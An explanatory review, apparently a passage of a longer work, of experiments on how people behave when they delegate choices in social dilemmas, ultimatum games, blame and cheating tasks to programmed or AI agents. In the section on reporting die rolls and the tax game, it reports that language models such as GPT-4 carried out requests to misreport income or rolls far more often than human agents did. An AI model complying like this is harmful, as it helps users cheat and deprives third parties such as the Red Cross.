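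Lower salience could lead a person to help without making them care more about the other person. Suppose they multiply their own payoff by s, which measures how strongly the reward stands out. In the helping game, they then help if 3α is at least s. If s is 1 in direct play, they help when α is at least 1/3, the usual threshold. If programming an agent lowers s to 0.6, the threshold falls to 0.2. A person with α = 0.25 would then refuse to help in direct play but program an agent that helps.

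But raising α from 0.25 to 0.4 and leaving s at 1 would produce the same two choices, so we can't tell from a higher rate of cooperation whether people think less about their own reward or care more about others. The responders' choices help distinguish these explanations. If programming had only raised α, responders should have accepted more unfair offers, but they accepted fewer.

Lower salience alone can't explain the refusals either, because 2 tickets are better than none at any s above zero. The person must also care about a norm that favours refusing unfair offers. Suppose refusing is worth 1.5 tickets to them. They accept 2 tickets when s = 1, but when s = 0.6 the 2 tickets feel like 1.2 and they refuse. Together, the norm and lower salience could also explain the larger offers and the extra cooperation, although the experiments didn't measure s or the value of refusing in these units.

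In 2016, de Melo and colleagues preferred another explanation, that people treat an agent as a lasting representative of their values and want it to make a good impression. They dropped it in 2018 because participants were anonymous and met each counterpart only once. Those conditions don't rule it out, since people may behave well out of habit or to think well of themselves. The third experiment is stronger evidence against it, because the same pattern appeared without an agent.

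The second experiment is also evidence against the idea that distance makes people care less. Participants who programmed an agent felt further from their counterpart than those who played directly (3.20 versus 2.70 on a seven-point scale), yet they held to fairness more strictly.

The 2018 explanation doesn't account for the rise in proposers' offers. Proposers only had to tell their agent how much to offer, so they had no list of cases to keep consistent. If this small increase is real, then deciding ahead, or having an agent at all, must raise offers even when there is only one case to decide.

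### The same choices without an agent

Economists had long used a procedure that resembles programming an agent, called the strategy method. Participants state in advance what they would do in every situation that may arise, and the experimenter applies the answer for the situation that comes up. For example, a responder might mark "accept" or "reject" beside every offer from 0 to 20 tickets, which gives researchers 21 answers instead of one. The procedure should not change the choices of someone who cares only about the outcome, because each answer matters only if that offer arrives.

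De Melo and colleagues' third experiment separated the effect of using an agent from the effect of deciding in advance. Responders who programmed an agent accepted 45% of unfair offers, those who stated their decisions in advance without an agent (the strategy method) accepted 46%, and those who played directly accepted 60%. The first two groups each differed significantly from direct play but not from each other. In a two-page summary of the studies, the researchers say that the effect is "not necessarily specific to autonomous machines".

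Deciding in advance accounts for an estimated 14 of the 15 percentage points and the agent for one, but this split is very uncertain. Each average has a standard error of about 4 points, so the 95% interval for the agent's own effect runs from about 12 points less acceptance to 10 points more. The experiment shows that people don't need an agent to become stricter, but it doesn't rule out that using one also makes them more or less strict.

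De Melo and colleagues also deliberately gave the agents almost no autonomy. Both groups filled in a similar form, and the main difference was whether the instructions mentioned customising an agent or reporting decisions ahead of time. The comparison therefore doesn't show what happens when an agent interprets vague instructions or makes choices that the person it acts for never considered.

Earlier comparisons of the strategy method with direct response mostly support this result for the ultimatum game. De Melo and colleagues cite a survey by Güth and Tietz, who found that proposers made more equal offers after considering all the options in advance. A meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues found that the method led to larger offers and made responders more likely to reject unfair ones. Blount and Bazerman found that people showed a stronger concern for fairness when they judged the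 possible offers one after another than when they saw them all at once. So people don't seem to need to see every offer at once to care more about fairness, though they may still compare each offer with the ones before it.

But Brandts and Charness found no difference between the two methods in the prisoner's dilemma or in chicken. The 2019 study found its effect in a prisoner's dilemma, where programming should have done little if it is just the strategy method. The ten rounds may explain the difference, or using an agent may have a larger effect in social dilemmas than it did in the ultimatum game. Brandts and Charness may also have missed a small effect.

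No one has yet run the air conditioner game with a third group that states its choices in advance but doesn't program a car. If this group cooperated as much as the programmers, the effect there wouldn't require a machine either. The best reading for now is that deciding in advance accounts for most of the effect on responders to unfair offers. In social dilemmas, nobody knows how much of the effect comes from deciding in advance and how much from programming a machine.

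If people cooperate more mainly because they decide in advance, then what users are asked to decide, and when, could matter more than whether a product uses AI. Owners who have to approve each purchase or lane change as it comes up would be doing something like playing the game directly. Filling in a paper form beforehand could have the same benefit as programming an agent, but only if people follow what they wrote, so the agent's practical advantage may be that it carries out the plan.

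Programming an agent doesn't always change behaviour. Researchers had earlier asked people to write agents as cheap substitutes for human players in simulations, and some found that the agents acted just as the people who wrote them did, for example in economic exchanges and parking simulations. In a game about trust and revenge, Azaria and colleagues found no difference in trust but slightly more revenge when people acted through agents. Other studies found the opposite effect. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado and colleagues, 2023) found that automatic safety systems weakened reciprocity between people driving robotic cars remotely. Those drivers left the coordination to a machine, whereas de Melo's participants had to decide what the machine would do.

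### Different people in each group

None of these experiments directly observed the same person having a selfish preference in the moment and a fairer one in advance. In the first air conditioner experiment, half the participants programmed and the other half drove. All four of the 2018 experiments also put different people in the direct and agent groups. In the first three, each person played both the ultimatum and the impunity game, but played both directly or both through an agent.

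The programming experiments show how a change of procedure shifts a group's average. In one of the car surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, by contrast, the same people answered for their own car and for other people's, so their answers can show that one person wants one kind of car for themselves and another for everyone else.

Random assignment still allows a conclusion about individuals. In the second experiment, people accepted 62% of unfair offers directly and 39% through agents. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 23 of every 100 direct decisions would have changed from acceptance to refusal if the direct players had programmed agents instead. The number could be as high as 61 if another 38 would have changed from refusal to acceptance. It's therefore impossible to tell from the averages whether programming made a minority much stricter or changed nearly everyone's decision.

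An experiment that put the same people through both procedures would narrow this range, but someone who has just told an agent to refuse 2 tickets may also refuse them in direct play to be consistent, which would hide part of the effect. To reduce this problem, researchers could vary the order and leave some weeks between the sessions. Even then, a person who accepts 2 tickets today and programs an agent to refuse them next month may have the same view of a fair offer both times, but find it harder to act on with the tickets in front of them. The experiment also wouldn't settle which of the two choices their agent should follow.

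## Programmed agents in groups that must reach a shared target

In the air conditioner game, each driver who holds back helps the other three a little, whatever the others do. Other joint efforts help only once they reach a certain size. A flood wall with a gap in it keeps out very little water, and the people who paid for the rest of it lose their money as well as their homes. Researchers study such efforts with the collective-risk dilemma, which Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008 to model efforts to prevent dangerous climate change.

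Two experiments with programmed agents used different versions of a game in which each player starts with 40 units and can contribute up to 4 to a shared account in each of ten rounds. The target is half of the group's starting total, so a fair share is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. If the group reaches the target, players keep what they have left. If it doesn't, a single random draw decides whether they all lose what they have left. The table gives the average expected payoff per player.

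| Version | Everyone gives 20 | Nobody gives anything | The group falls 2 short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six players, target 120, 90% risk | 20 | 4 | about 2 |
| Four players, target 80, 50% risk | 20 | 20 | about 10 |

A player who gives nothing while the others reach the target keeps all 40, so players are tempted to let others pay. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, though, giving nothing isn't always the best selfish choice, because one player's money can decide whether the group reaches the target. If the other five players in the larger game will give 100 between them, even a selfish player should give the missing 20, which leaves 20 for certain instead of an expected 4. Filling any gap smaller than 36 would be worth it. If the others will give almost nothing, no single player can reach the target, so a selfish player should keep everything. As in the stag hunt, the best choice depends on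 what the others will do, so an agent may need a good forecast more than a high social weight.

In the four-player game, a group that gives nothing earns as much on average as one that reaches the target. Only people who dislike risk have a reason to prefer success, so a group that misses the target may have chosen to gamble. But if the other three players have each given 20, the fourth can complete the target at no expected cost and raise each of their expected payoffs from 10 to 20. Any positive weight on the others' payoffs is then enough reason to do so.

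In both versions, a group that just misses the target is worse off than one that contributes nothing, because it has spent almost the full amount and still faces the risk.

### Six players and a 90% risk

For *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos and colleagues ran the six-player game at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, mostly with students. Players could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each round.

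| Who made the contributions | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Six agents, each chosen from a list of five | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Six agents, each customised by a participant | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 11 (69%) |

Participants who chose from the list saw the agents labelled only with letters. Three agents gave the same amount every round, either 0, 2 or 4. A reciprocal agent gave only if the other five players had together given at least 10 in the previous round, and a compensating agent gave only if they had given at most 10. Participants who customised an agent set its first contribution, a threshold, and how much it should give when the others gave more than, less than or exactly the threshold.

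An earlier version of the paper, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), reports that people most often chose the agent that always gave 2 or the compensating one. Compared with the predictions of a model of direct play, fewer people chose the agent that never gave, and more chose the reciprocal agent or the one that always gave 4. Among the customised agents, 41% were compensating, 31% always gave 2, 10% were reciprocal and 8% never gave.

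Compensating agents help a group reach its target, but they also save their owners money whenever others give plenty, so they aren't especially generous. Fernández Domingos and colleagues consider such strategies mostly selfish. Most participants said they wanted to make the group more likely to succeed rather than to benefit personally. But at a 90% risk, a selfish person also wants the group to succeed, so these answers are weak evidence that participants cared about the others.

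The success rates come from very few groups. The 90 people who chose an agent from the list produced only 15 results, because all six members of a group succeed or fail together. Counting both kinds of agent, 20 of 23 delegating groups succeeded, compared with 8 of 12 groups that played directly. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts. If two more of those 12 groups had succeeded, their rate would have been 83% and the gap would have almost disappeared. The researchers had run those 12 groups for an earlier experiment, so they didn't randomly assign people to play directly or through an agent. COVID-19 stopped them from running more sessions with customised agents and mixed groups.

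Payoffs varied more in all three conditions with agents than among people playing directly. Suppose one participant picks the agent that never gives, another picks the one that always gives 4, and the other four pick the one that always gives 2. The group gives 12 per round and reaches 120 exactly, but the first participant keeps 40 and the second keeps nothing. A person playing directly might have noticed the imbalance after a few rounds and given less, but in this experiment the agents' owners could only watch.

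Most participants in both delegation conditions would rather play the game themselves next time. Han and colleagues suspect that the inequality is the reason, but Fernández Domingos and colleagues point to a reluctance to give up control. People who had customised their agent were more willing to use one again than people who had picked one from the list.

The researchers filled the mixed groups with agents from successful customised groups, hoping to encourage people to give more. In successful mixed groups, people gave 4 more often than in successful groups of people only, but they also gave 0 more often. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a paper on language models playing this game, mentions theoretical work in which adaptive players compensate for the effort of artificial agents. That prediction, which the paper doesn't test on people, could explain why adding cooperative agents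 didn't raise the success rate.

Afterwards, participants in the mixed groups said whether they thought the people or the agents had given more. In failed groups, 80% (12 of 15 participants, from five groups) thought the people had, although the agents had given 0.33% more. In successful groups, 48% thought so, although the agents had given 8.48% more. Fernández Domingos and colleagues conclude that people wrongly see agents as more selfish. But the failed groups provide a small sample, and people and agents in them had given practically the same amount. Across all the mixed groups, 28 of 48 participants thought the people had given more, which is close to chance. Most participants couldn't tell which members were agents, so they could do little more than guess. At most, the result suggests that people blame agents when a group fails.

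### Four players and a 50% risk

Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, ran a larger experiment with 460 people in 115 online groups. They used the four-player game and randomly varied whether participants played directly or programmed an agent, and whether they could give only 0, 2 or 4 per round or any whole number from 0 to 4. After the first game, they surprised participants with a second one in the same group, and people with agents could reprogram them before it started.

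In the first game, 42 of 71 delegating groups (59%) reached the target, compared with 37 of 44 groups (84%) that played directly. The breakdown below combines these totals with the paper's success rates. The delegation figures are approximate because the paper gives the success rate with five possible contributions only as around 50%.

| First game | Three possible contributions | Five possible contributions |
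|---|---|---|
| Direct play | 17 of 22 groups (77%) | 20 of 22 groups (91%) |
| Through agents | about 20 of 27 groups (74%) | about 22 of 44 groups (50%) |

With three possible contributions, delegating groups gave significantly more than groups that played directly. They averaged 91.78, above the target of 80, but didn't succeed significantly more often. With five possible contributions, the two kinds of groups didn't differ significantly in how much they gave, and delegating groups succeeded significantly less often (p = 0.001).

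After reprogramming, the delegating groups with three possible contributions averaged 79.85, almost exactly the target. But their totals were much more spread out than those of groups that played directly, so the average doesn't show that most of them reached it. Reprogramming also didn't close the gap in success when there were five possible contributions. Direct play again succeeded in 91% of groups, and delegation again did significantly worse.

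In the second game, delegators whose group had failed in the first raised their contributions much more than delegators whose group had succeeded, many of whom cut back. Direct players whose group had failed tended to give even less the second time, and their groups were more likely to fail again. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that delegation protects people from feeling betrayed and could help sustain cooperation over many games.

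But only seven groups that played directly failed the first game, so the evidence that failure made direct players give up is thin. At a 50% risk, giving up also costs nothing on average. Terrucha and colleagues explain in their methods that, before the second game, delegators could see how everyone in their group had programmed their agents. They could check whether a low contributor had meant to give so little, which direct players had to guess. This might have made delegators more forgiving even if using an agent had no such effect.

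The two experiments appear to conflict, but there may be little to explain. With the three possible contributions that both experiments used, delegating groups succeeded about 74% of the time in 2025 and 87% in 2022, a difference that chance could easily produce with so few groups. Terrucha and colleagues note that the 2025 groups were smaller, the risk was lower, and some players had finer control over what they gave, which might also explain the apparent conflict. The clearest result in either experiment is that direct play did better when there were five possible contributions. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* overstates the evidence when it summarises earlier research as showing that people who delegate in this game succeed more often.

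### Firm agents and near misses

In the 2022 experiment, failing groups mostly diverged from successful ones between the fourth and sixth rounds, when people in failing groups began to give 0 more often. In direct play, when one person stops giving, the others see a lower total in the next round and may stop too, out of anger or because the target now looks out of reach.

An agent whose settings nobody can change doesn't have such lapses. If its owner planned for it to give 2, it still gives 2 in the sixth round, even if the owner would have been tempted to stop. Fernández Domingos and colleagues therefore describe agents as commitment devices, which bind a person now to a later action they might be tempted to abandon.

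Owners can still plan to retaliate by programming an agent to stop giving when others do. In the 2025 experiment, only 16 of 284 delegators programmed agents that would give the same amount whatever happened. But in the 2022 experiment, people who customised an agent chose compensating rules, which give more when others give too little, about four times as often as reciprocal ones.

The same firmness can make a group narrowly miss its target. Suppose four people program their agents to give 2 per round, but one sets their agent's first contribution to 0.

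1. The group gives 6 in the first round and 8 in each of the next eight, so it has 70 after nine rounds.
2. It needs 10 in the last round, and the agents will give 8.
3. If people were playing directly, any of them could give 4 instead of 2. This would cost that person 2 units and remove a 50% chance of losing about 20.
4. The agents give 8, and the group finishes on 78. The average expected payoff falls from about 20 to about 10.

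Terrucha and colleagues call such failures precision errors. Their agents had some flexibility. Participants set a starting contribution, a reply to each average amount the others might have given in the previous round, and a total in the shared account that would switch the agent to a second set of replies. In the example, an owner who had set the switch at 70 and the second set of replies to 4 would have brought the group to its target. But none of the settings depended on how many rounds were left, so an owner couldn't tell an agent to make up any shortfall in the last round. In a statement from VUB, Tom Lenaerts, one of the researchers, said the agents were consistent but struggled with unexpected circumstances and last-minute decisions.

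The number of settings may be part of the problem. An agent had eight settings with three possible contributions and twelve with five. Finer steps helped direct players make small corrections, but people who programmed agents had to get more settings right before they knew whom they were playing with. Terrucha and colleagues also suggest that five options make direct play less hostile, because a selfish player can give 1 instead of nothing, which may provoke the others less.

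Many direct players gave more than 2 per round early in the game and less later, which few agents did. Agents were more likely to give more than 2 per round throughout, which was rare in direct play. Direct players can see the total, so they don't need to keep giving extra to be safe.

Neither experiment shows that people gave more because they were bound to their plans. Delegators decided in advance and also couldn't change their minds during the game, so the two effects can't be separated. In the air conditioner experiments, people cooperated more even when they could reprogram their cars during the game, perhaps because deciding ahead makes the immediate reward less salient. A useful test would add a group whose members program an agent but can override it in any round. If they gave as much as people with fixed agents, commitment would not be needed, and they might also avoid the near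 misses.

### Errors before the game and during it

People also make mistakes when they play directly. In *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024) used a mathematical model to compare the damage from these mistakes with the damage from choosing the wrong agent. They simulated a population of 100 players in the six-player game with a 90% risk. Each player intends to follow one of five strategies, the same types as the agents on the 2022 list, and players tend to copy others who earn more. The researchers then calculated how common each strategy becomes in the long run.

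Every player makes mistakes with the same probability, but when they can make them depends on how they play. Someone who plays directly may give the wrong amount in any of the ten rounds. Someone who programs an agent may get any of its four settings wrong, and someone who picks a ready-made agent may pick the wrong one. The agents then follow their programs without error.

Without mistakes, three strategies dominate: always giving 2, reciprocating and compensating. Players using any mix of these strategies all give 2 every round and reach exactly the target of 120. Mistakes let the strategy of giving nothing spread. It spreads sharply in direct play as soon as mistakes are possible, but more slowly at first with agents. As a result, populations that program agents are more successful than those that play directly up to an error probability of about 16%, and populations that pick ready-made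 agents are more successful up to about 45%.

Some of this advantage comes from having fewer chances to make a mistake. In a group of six, direct players make 60 decisions, programmers choose 24 settings, and people who pick ready-made agents make 6 choices. If each choice has a 1% chance of error, the chance that nobody makes a mistake is 55% for direct players, 79% for programmers and 94% for people who pick ready-made agents. The actual difference is somewhat smaller, because a wrong setting may affect many rounds or none. The researchers also had no experimental evidence that the error probabilities are equal. Choosing the right number in a table of hypothetical situations is probably harder than giving the amount one intends to give.

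The model also doesn't let direct players notice a mistake and make up for it later, which they seem to have done well in the 2025 experiment. It therefore supports the claim that delegation has an advantage only when people are unlikely to correct their mistakes during the game. That might be true of a household that would otherwise have to decide every few minutes how much power to draw from a shared battery, but it is less likely to be true of a few attentive people who can track the group's total as a deadline approaches.

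In the model, people who program agents contribute more than direct players only up to an error probability of about 10%. Between 10% and 16%, they give less on average but reach the target more often, which is the opposite of the pattern in the experiments. A designer who judged agents by how much they gave would therefore rank them wrongly in this range, and would also have been misled by the 91.78 that delegating groups gave in 2025.

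Delegation keeps its advantage at higher error probabilities in larger groups than in smaller ones. This is consistent with the results being more favourable for agents in groups of six than in groups of four, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to confirm the effect of group size.

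## How delegation can make people more selfish or less honest

Acting through someone else can also make people more selfish. In three laboratory experiments, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010, *Self-Interest through Delegation*) compared principals who set a recipient's share of the money themselves, round after round, with principals who hired an agent to set it. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

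*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reviews this literature and reports that the principals tended to pick the agents who gave least. A principal can get a smaller gift without asking for one by switching to a stingier agent, which gives agents who want more work a reason to give less. Afterwards, the principal can think that somebody else set the amount, and the agent can think that they were only doing their job.

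Being able to choose among agents may matter a lot. Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020), in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, let principals either divide the money themselves or pass the decision to an agent. The principals who kept the decision gave less than the agents did. Perhaps selfish people keep the decision to make sure of their money, and the option to delegate mostly attracts people who care less about keeping it all.

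### Who gets the blame

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured how much responsibility people escape by delegating. Students in Zurich played in groups of four. One player, the dictator, chose between a fair split of 20 points (5 each) and an unfair split that gave the dictator and a second player 9 each and the two receivers 1 each. In some versions, the dictator could hand this choice to the second player, who then had to make it. One receiver, chosen at random, could then spend 1 point to take up to 7 points away from the other players.

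The table shows the average number of points that receivers took away after an unfair split. The last row is from a version where the dictator could hand the choice to a computerised die but not to the second player.

| Who chose the unfair split | Taken from the dictator | Taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second player, after the dictator delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
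| The die, after the dictator delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person therefore removed about two thirds of the dictator's punishment. It also gave dictators a higher expected payoff. Second players chose the unfair split 40% of the time, so a dictator who delegated could expect 0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) = 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.73 for choosing the unfair split directly and 4.80 for choosing the fair one. When receivers could punish, 56% of dictators delegated, compared with 17% when they couldn't. In a version with ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and receivers never started punishing the delegating dictators more.

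But outcomes for the receivers hardly changed. With punishment possible, 61% of groups ended with the fair split when dictators could delegate and 63% when they couldn't. Without punishment, the shares were 20% and 35%, but with about 35 groups in each version, that difference could be due to chance. So the experiment shows that people delegate to escape blame, but it gives much weaker evidence that this leaves others with less.

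Bartling and Fischbacher explain the punishments with a measure of responsibility, which asks how much each player's move raised the probability of the unfair split. Given how people actually played, that probability was about 39% before anyone moved. It rose to 40% when the dictator delegated and to 100% when the second player chose the unfair split. The dictator therefore caused about 2% of the increase and the second player 98%. (Receivers were less forgiving, and gave the dictator about a quarter of the two players' punishment.)

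This calculation depends on the second player being hard to predict. If second players chose the unfair split 95% of the time and dictators behaved as before, the dictator's share of responsibility would rise to 84%. On this view, delegating to software that reliably acts selfishly should do little to reduce the principal's responsibility.

It is less clear whether observers see it that way. Receivers took 4.64 points from dictators who chose unfairly in person, but fewer from dictators in the same version who used the die, even though a die has no intentions. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) also cites an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which people who delegated a task that went badly were punished less if they had delegated it to a machine rather than a person.

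### Reporting die rolls through a machine

People can instruct a machine in more ways than they would normally instruct an employee, and Köbis and colleagues tested whether the method affects cheating. In their first study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35. Reporting ten sixes paid 60 cents, so the most a person could gain by cheating was 25 cents.

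One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to use a simple machine agent, which they instructed in one of three ways.

| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Entered each roll | 95% |
| Exact rules | Chose what the machine should report for each number from 1 to 6 | about 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of past reports, from honest to always 6 | about 50% |
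| General goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study.

The dial may make honesty look rarer than it is. Only one of its seven settings counts as honest, so people choosing at random would appear dishonest 86% of the time, which is about what the researchers found. But if participants had chosen at random, only one in six of the dishonest ones would have chosen full profit. The actual share was between a third and a half, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

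The drop from 95% to 75% under exact rules surprised the researchers, because these participants had to spell out every lie. It also seems to conflict with the fairer choices de Melo's participants made when they programmed an agent. One difference is that a low offer in de Melo's study took lottery tickets from someone the participant believed to be another participant, whereas here the money came from a research budget.

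The rules group also decided in advance what to report, while the self-report group entered each roll as it came up. No group wrote rules without delegating to a machine, so nobody knows how much of the 20-point drop came from delegating rather than from deciding in advance.

### What a vague instruction hides

Someone who has to write exact rules and wants the full 60 cents must enter a 6 beside 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which makes five false reports. With the dial, the same person only has to turn it once towards "maximize profit", which is an ordinary thing to want. The machine converts that setting into misreported rolls, so the person never has to say, even to themselves, that they want false reports.

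Köbis and colleagues describe this as a lower moral cost. Suppose someone feels as bad about writing five false rules as about losing 40 cents, but only as bad about turning the dial as about losing 10. For a gain of 25 cents, they will stay honest with the rules and cheat with the dial, although they value honesty equally in both. The same could happen with a social weight α. A person might refuse to write "take the other player's money whenever you can" and still ask for the best return, which amounts to α = 0 if the machine follows the request literally.

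Participants knew what they were asking for. When the researchers asked a separate group to predict what a machine trained on each set of reports would do, the most common answers were correct. The vagueness seems to give people an excuse more than it hides what the machine will do.

Another possibility is that participants take the dial as permission to pursue profit. When an experimenter offers a setting called "maximize profit", participants may infer that profit is a legitimate goal, and those who do have no reason to feel guilty about wanting it or to hide that they do. The researchers got similar results after relabelling the ends of the dial "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", but those labels imply the same permission.

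Köbis and colleagues predicted that more participants would delegate when they could use a vaguer method, such as training data or a general goal, but about half delegated with every method. The vaguer methods changed what people asked for once they were using them, but apparently didn't attract people who wanted an excuse.

Most people didn't ask for cheating when they gave instructions in ordinary language, even though it can be as vague as a dial. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for a human agent and for a language model. By their own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same as with exact rules. Independent readers put the figure at 40%, mainly because they saw requests for partial cheating in 25% of the instructions, while the writers reported them in 10%. Either the readers were too suspicious or some writers hinted at cheating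 they preferred not to admit.

Participants asked for about as much cheating from people as from machines. In a supplementary study, participants instead chose agents based on their past reports, much as Hamman's principals could, which let them get a selfish result without giving any instructions. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

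### When the agent can refuse

A human agent may refuse to cheat for someone else. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the die-roll instructions and paid them a bonus for doing what the writer of the instructions intended. When the writer wanted full cheating, 42% of these people complied, compared with 93% of the responses from GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. GPT-4 still complied when it received instructions written for a person, so the difference didn't come from people writing more bluntly to machines.

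The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that 35% of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross. When asked to declare no income, 26% of human agents and 61% of machine agents fully complied.

In the tax game, machine agents refused requests to declare nothing as often as human agents did, with 35% of each declaring all the income. People were much more likely to compromise, as 39% declared part of the income, compared with only 4% of machines.

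Writers labelled 145 of the 1,390 tax instructions as requests for full cheating. At the rates above, human agents would completely carry out about 38 of these requests and machines about 88, so delegating to machines would still lead to about 50 more cases of full cheating.

Köbis and colleagues also tested warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective than an outright ban on misreporting, and the ban worked best when it came at the end of the user's own message. Developers can't easily write such a ban for every task. The four models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current systems.

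### Whose money it is

The die-roll task is not a social dilemma, because if every participant cheats, they all earn more and only the researchers lose money. Someone willing to take 25 cents from a university may be unwilling to take it from another participant, so the 15% figure shouldn't be used to predict how many people would program a fair agent.

The tax game is a little closer to a social dilemma because hiding income takes money from the Red Cross, which most participants said they supported. But each dollar a participant hides only moves 35 cents from the Red Cross to the participant, so nothing is lost overall. Real taxes can create a social dilemma because they pay for things that evaders also use.

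In the tax game, participants wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income on average and human agents to declare 85.0%. The difference is statistically significant but small, and independent readers of the instructions couldn't detect it. This is weak evidence that people are more willing to harm a third party through a machine than through another person.

The effect of the form an instruction takes should carry over. A driver who would feel bad about telling a car to cut in ahead of a particular cyclist can choose a faster profile without thinking about any cyclist, and this does not depend on any particular attitude to research budgets. RC Trust's 2026 experiments with four games address the separate question of how strong the effect is when another participant bears the loss.

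### Letting ChatGPT make the payment

In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman (2025) studied a case in which the instruction leaves little to interpret. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient, and could have ChatGPT give the recipient the code needed to collect the payment. Around 35% of participants used ChatGPT, even though it brought no extra money and made the experiment take much longer.

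People who involved ChatGPT gave significantly less. In a control condition, an ordinary computer program replaced ChatGPT and the procedure stayed the same. Comparing the two conditions separates the effect of an apparently responsible AI from the effect of putting some distance between the two people.

Participants chose whether to involve the AI, and Tontrup and Sprigman found that those with a prosocial orientation, who would normally give more, were significantly more likely to involve it than selfish participants were. The researchers' explanation is that prosocial people feel more guilt when they break a norm of sharing, so they benefit more from having someone or something to share that guilt with.

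Using a human intermediary can also reduce blame, even when the intermediary has no real influence. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Coffman in which a dictator could take $10 from an intermediary, who then had nothing left to pass on to the recipient. Observers punished dictators less for this than for keeping the $10 directly, although the intermediary had no choice.

Participants who held ChatGPT more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to involve it, as we would expect if they were shifting blame. But wanting to involve ChatGPT could also have led them to see it as more responsible. Hüholt and Szech asked people to choose which of two charitable donations to make, a choice that didn't affect their own pay. People rated an AI's ability to make moral decisions more highly when they could delegate to it, particularly when real donations depended on the outcome.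 People who want to avoid a decision may convince themselves that they can trust the AI to make it.

### Agents built to score well

Blame and excuses seem less relevant to older studies in which people designed agents to negotiate or trade. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* summarises three such studies, by Grosz and colleagues, Elmalech and colleagues, and Manisterski and colleagues. In all three, the agents behaved more like the selfish player of game theory than people do when they deal with each other directly.

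In *Understanding How People Design Trading Agents over Time*, Manisterski, Lin and Kraus (2008) let designers revise their agents between tournaments. Most changed their agents' strategies to try to score better. Over time, they made the agents break more agreements and gave them more protection against deceitful partners. Average scores fell significantly and moved towards those of agents that played the game-theoretic equilibrium.

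Sensible revisions could produce this result if trading resembles the helping game, where each designer gains by switching to a selfish agent but all lose if everyone switches. The extra protection may also have lowered scores.

These designers may not have been selfish. A tournament presents the other agents as competitors and a high score as the goal. Someone who keeps their word in daily life might write an agent that breaks agreements for the same reason they would bluff at poker.

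### Telling the explanations apart

A principal may end up with a selfish agent because they want to shift blame, because they want to leave something unsaid, or because they treat designing the agent as an optimisation task. In each case the agent takes more than the principal would have taken in person, but the three causes would respond to different changes.

People can shift blame only to a delegate that can plausibly be blamed. Tontrup and Sprigman's control condition is designed to test for blame shifting by replacing ChatGPT with a plain program and keeping everything else the same. If people become more generous with the plain program, they were shifting some of the responsibility onto ChatGPT. When Bartling and Fischbacher removed the receivers' power to punish, far fewer dictators delegated.

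To test whether people want to avoid saying outright that they want to cheat, an experimenter can keep the machine the same and vary how people instruct it. Köbis and colleagues did this, and honesty was about 75% when people gave exact rules but about 15% when they set a dial. A better test would also rule out the possibility that people took the dial as permission to cheat. After a participant turned it to full profit, the experimenter could explain that the machine will report a 6 when the die shows a 1, and ask for confirmation. People who needed the vagueness should then turn the dial back, while people who were shifting blame could still confirm, because the machine would make the report.

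Neither change should affect designers who see the task as a puzzle with a best answer, because they have nothing to hide and would write the selfish rule out in full. The description of the task should affect them. To test this, an experimenter could keep the payoffs the same but tell half the designers that their agents will compete for a high score and tell the others to write down how they themselves would treat the other person. If only the first group writes selfish agents, describing the task as a contest is responsible.

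De Melo's ultimatum games left little room for any of the three. Participants who programmed an agent to reject unfair offers can't have been maximising their winnings. The agents had almost no autonomy, so they were hard to blame, and participants had to specify exactly which offers to make or accept. By contrast, a buyer who tells a shopping assistant to get the best deal it can doesn't say what the assistant may do to the seller, and can blame the assistant if it behaves badly.

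## Instructing language models to play social dilemmas

People instruct a language model in sentences, which usually specify less than a table of settings does. Suppose a woman wants an agent to sell her used car. A dealer would give her $18,000, and the buyer could get a similar car from a dealer for $22,000, so any price in between leaves both better off. She thinks $20,000 is fair because it splits the $4,000 gain evenly, but her instruction to the agent, "Get me the best price you can," doesn't mention fairness.

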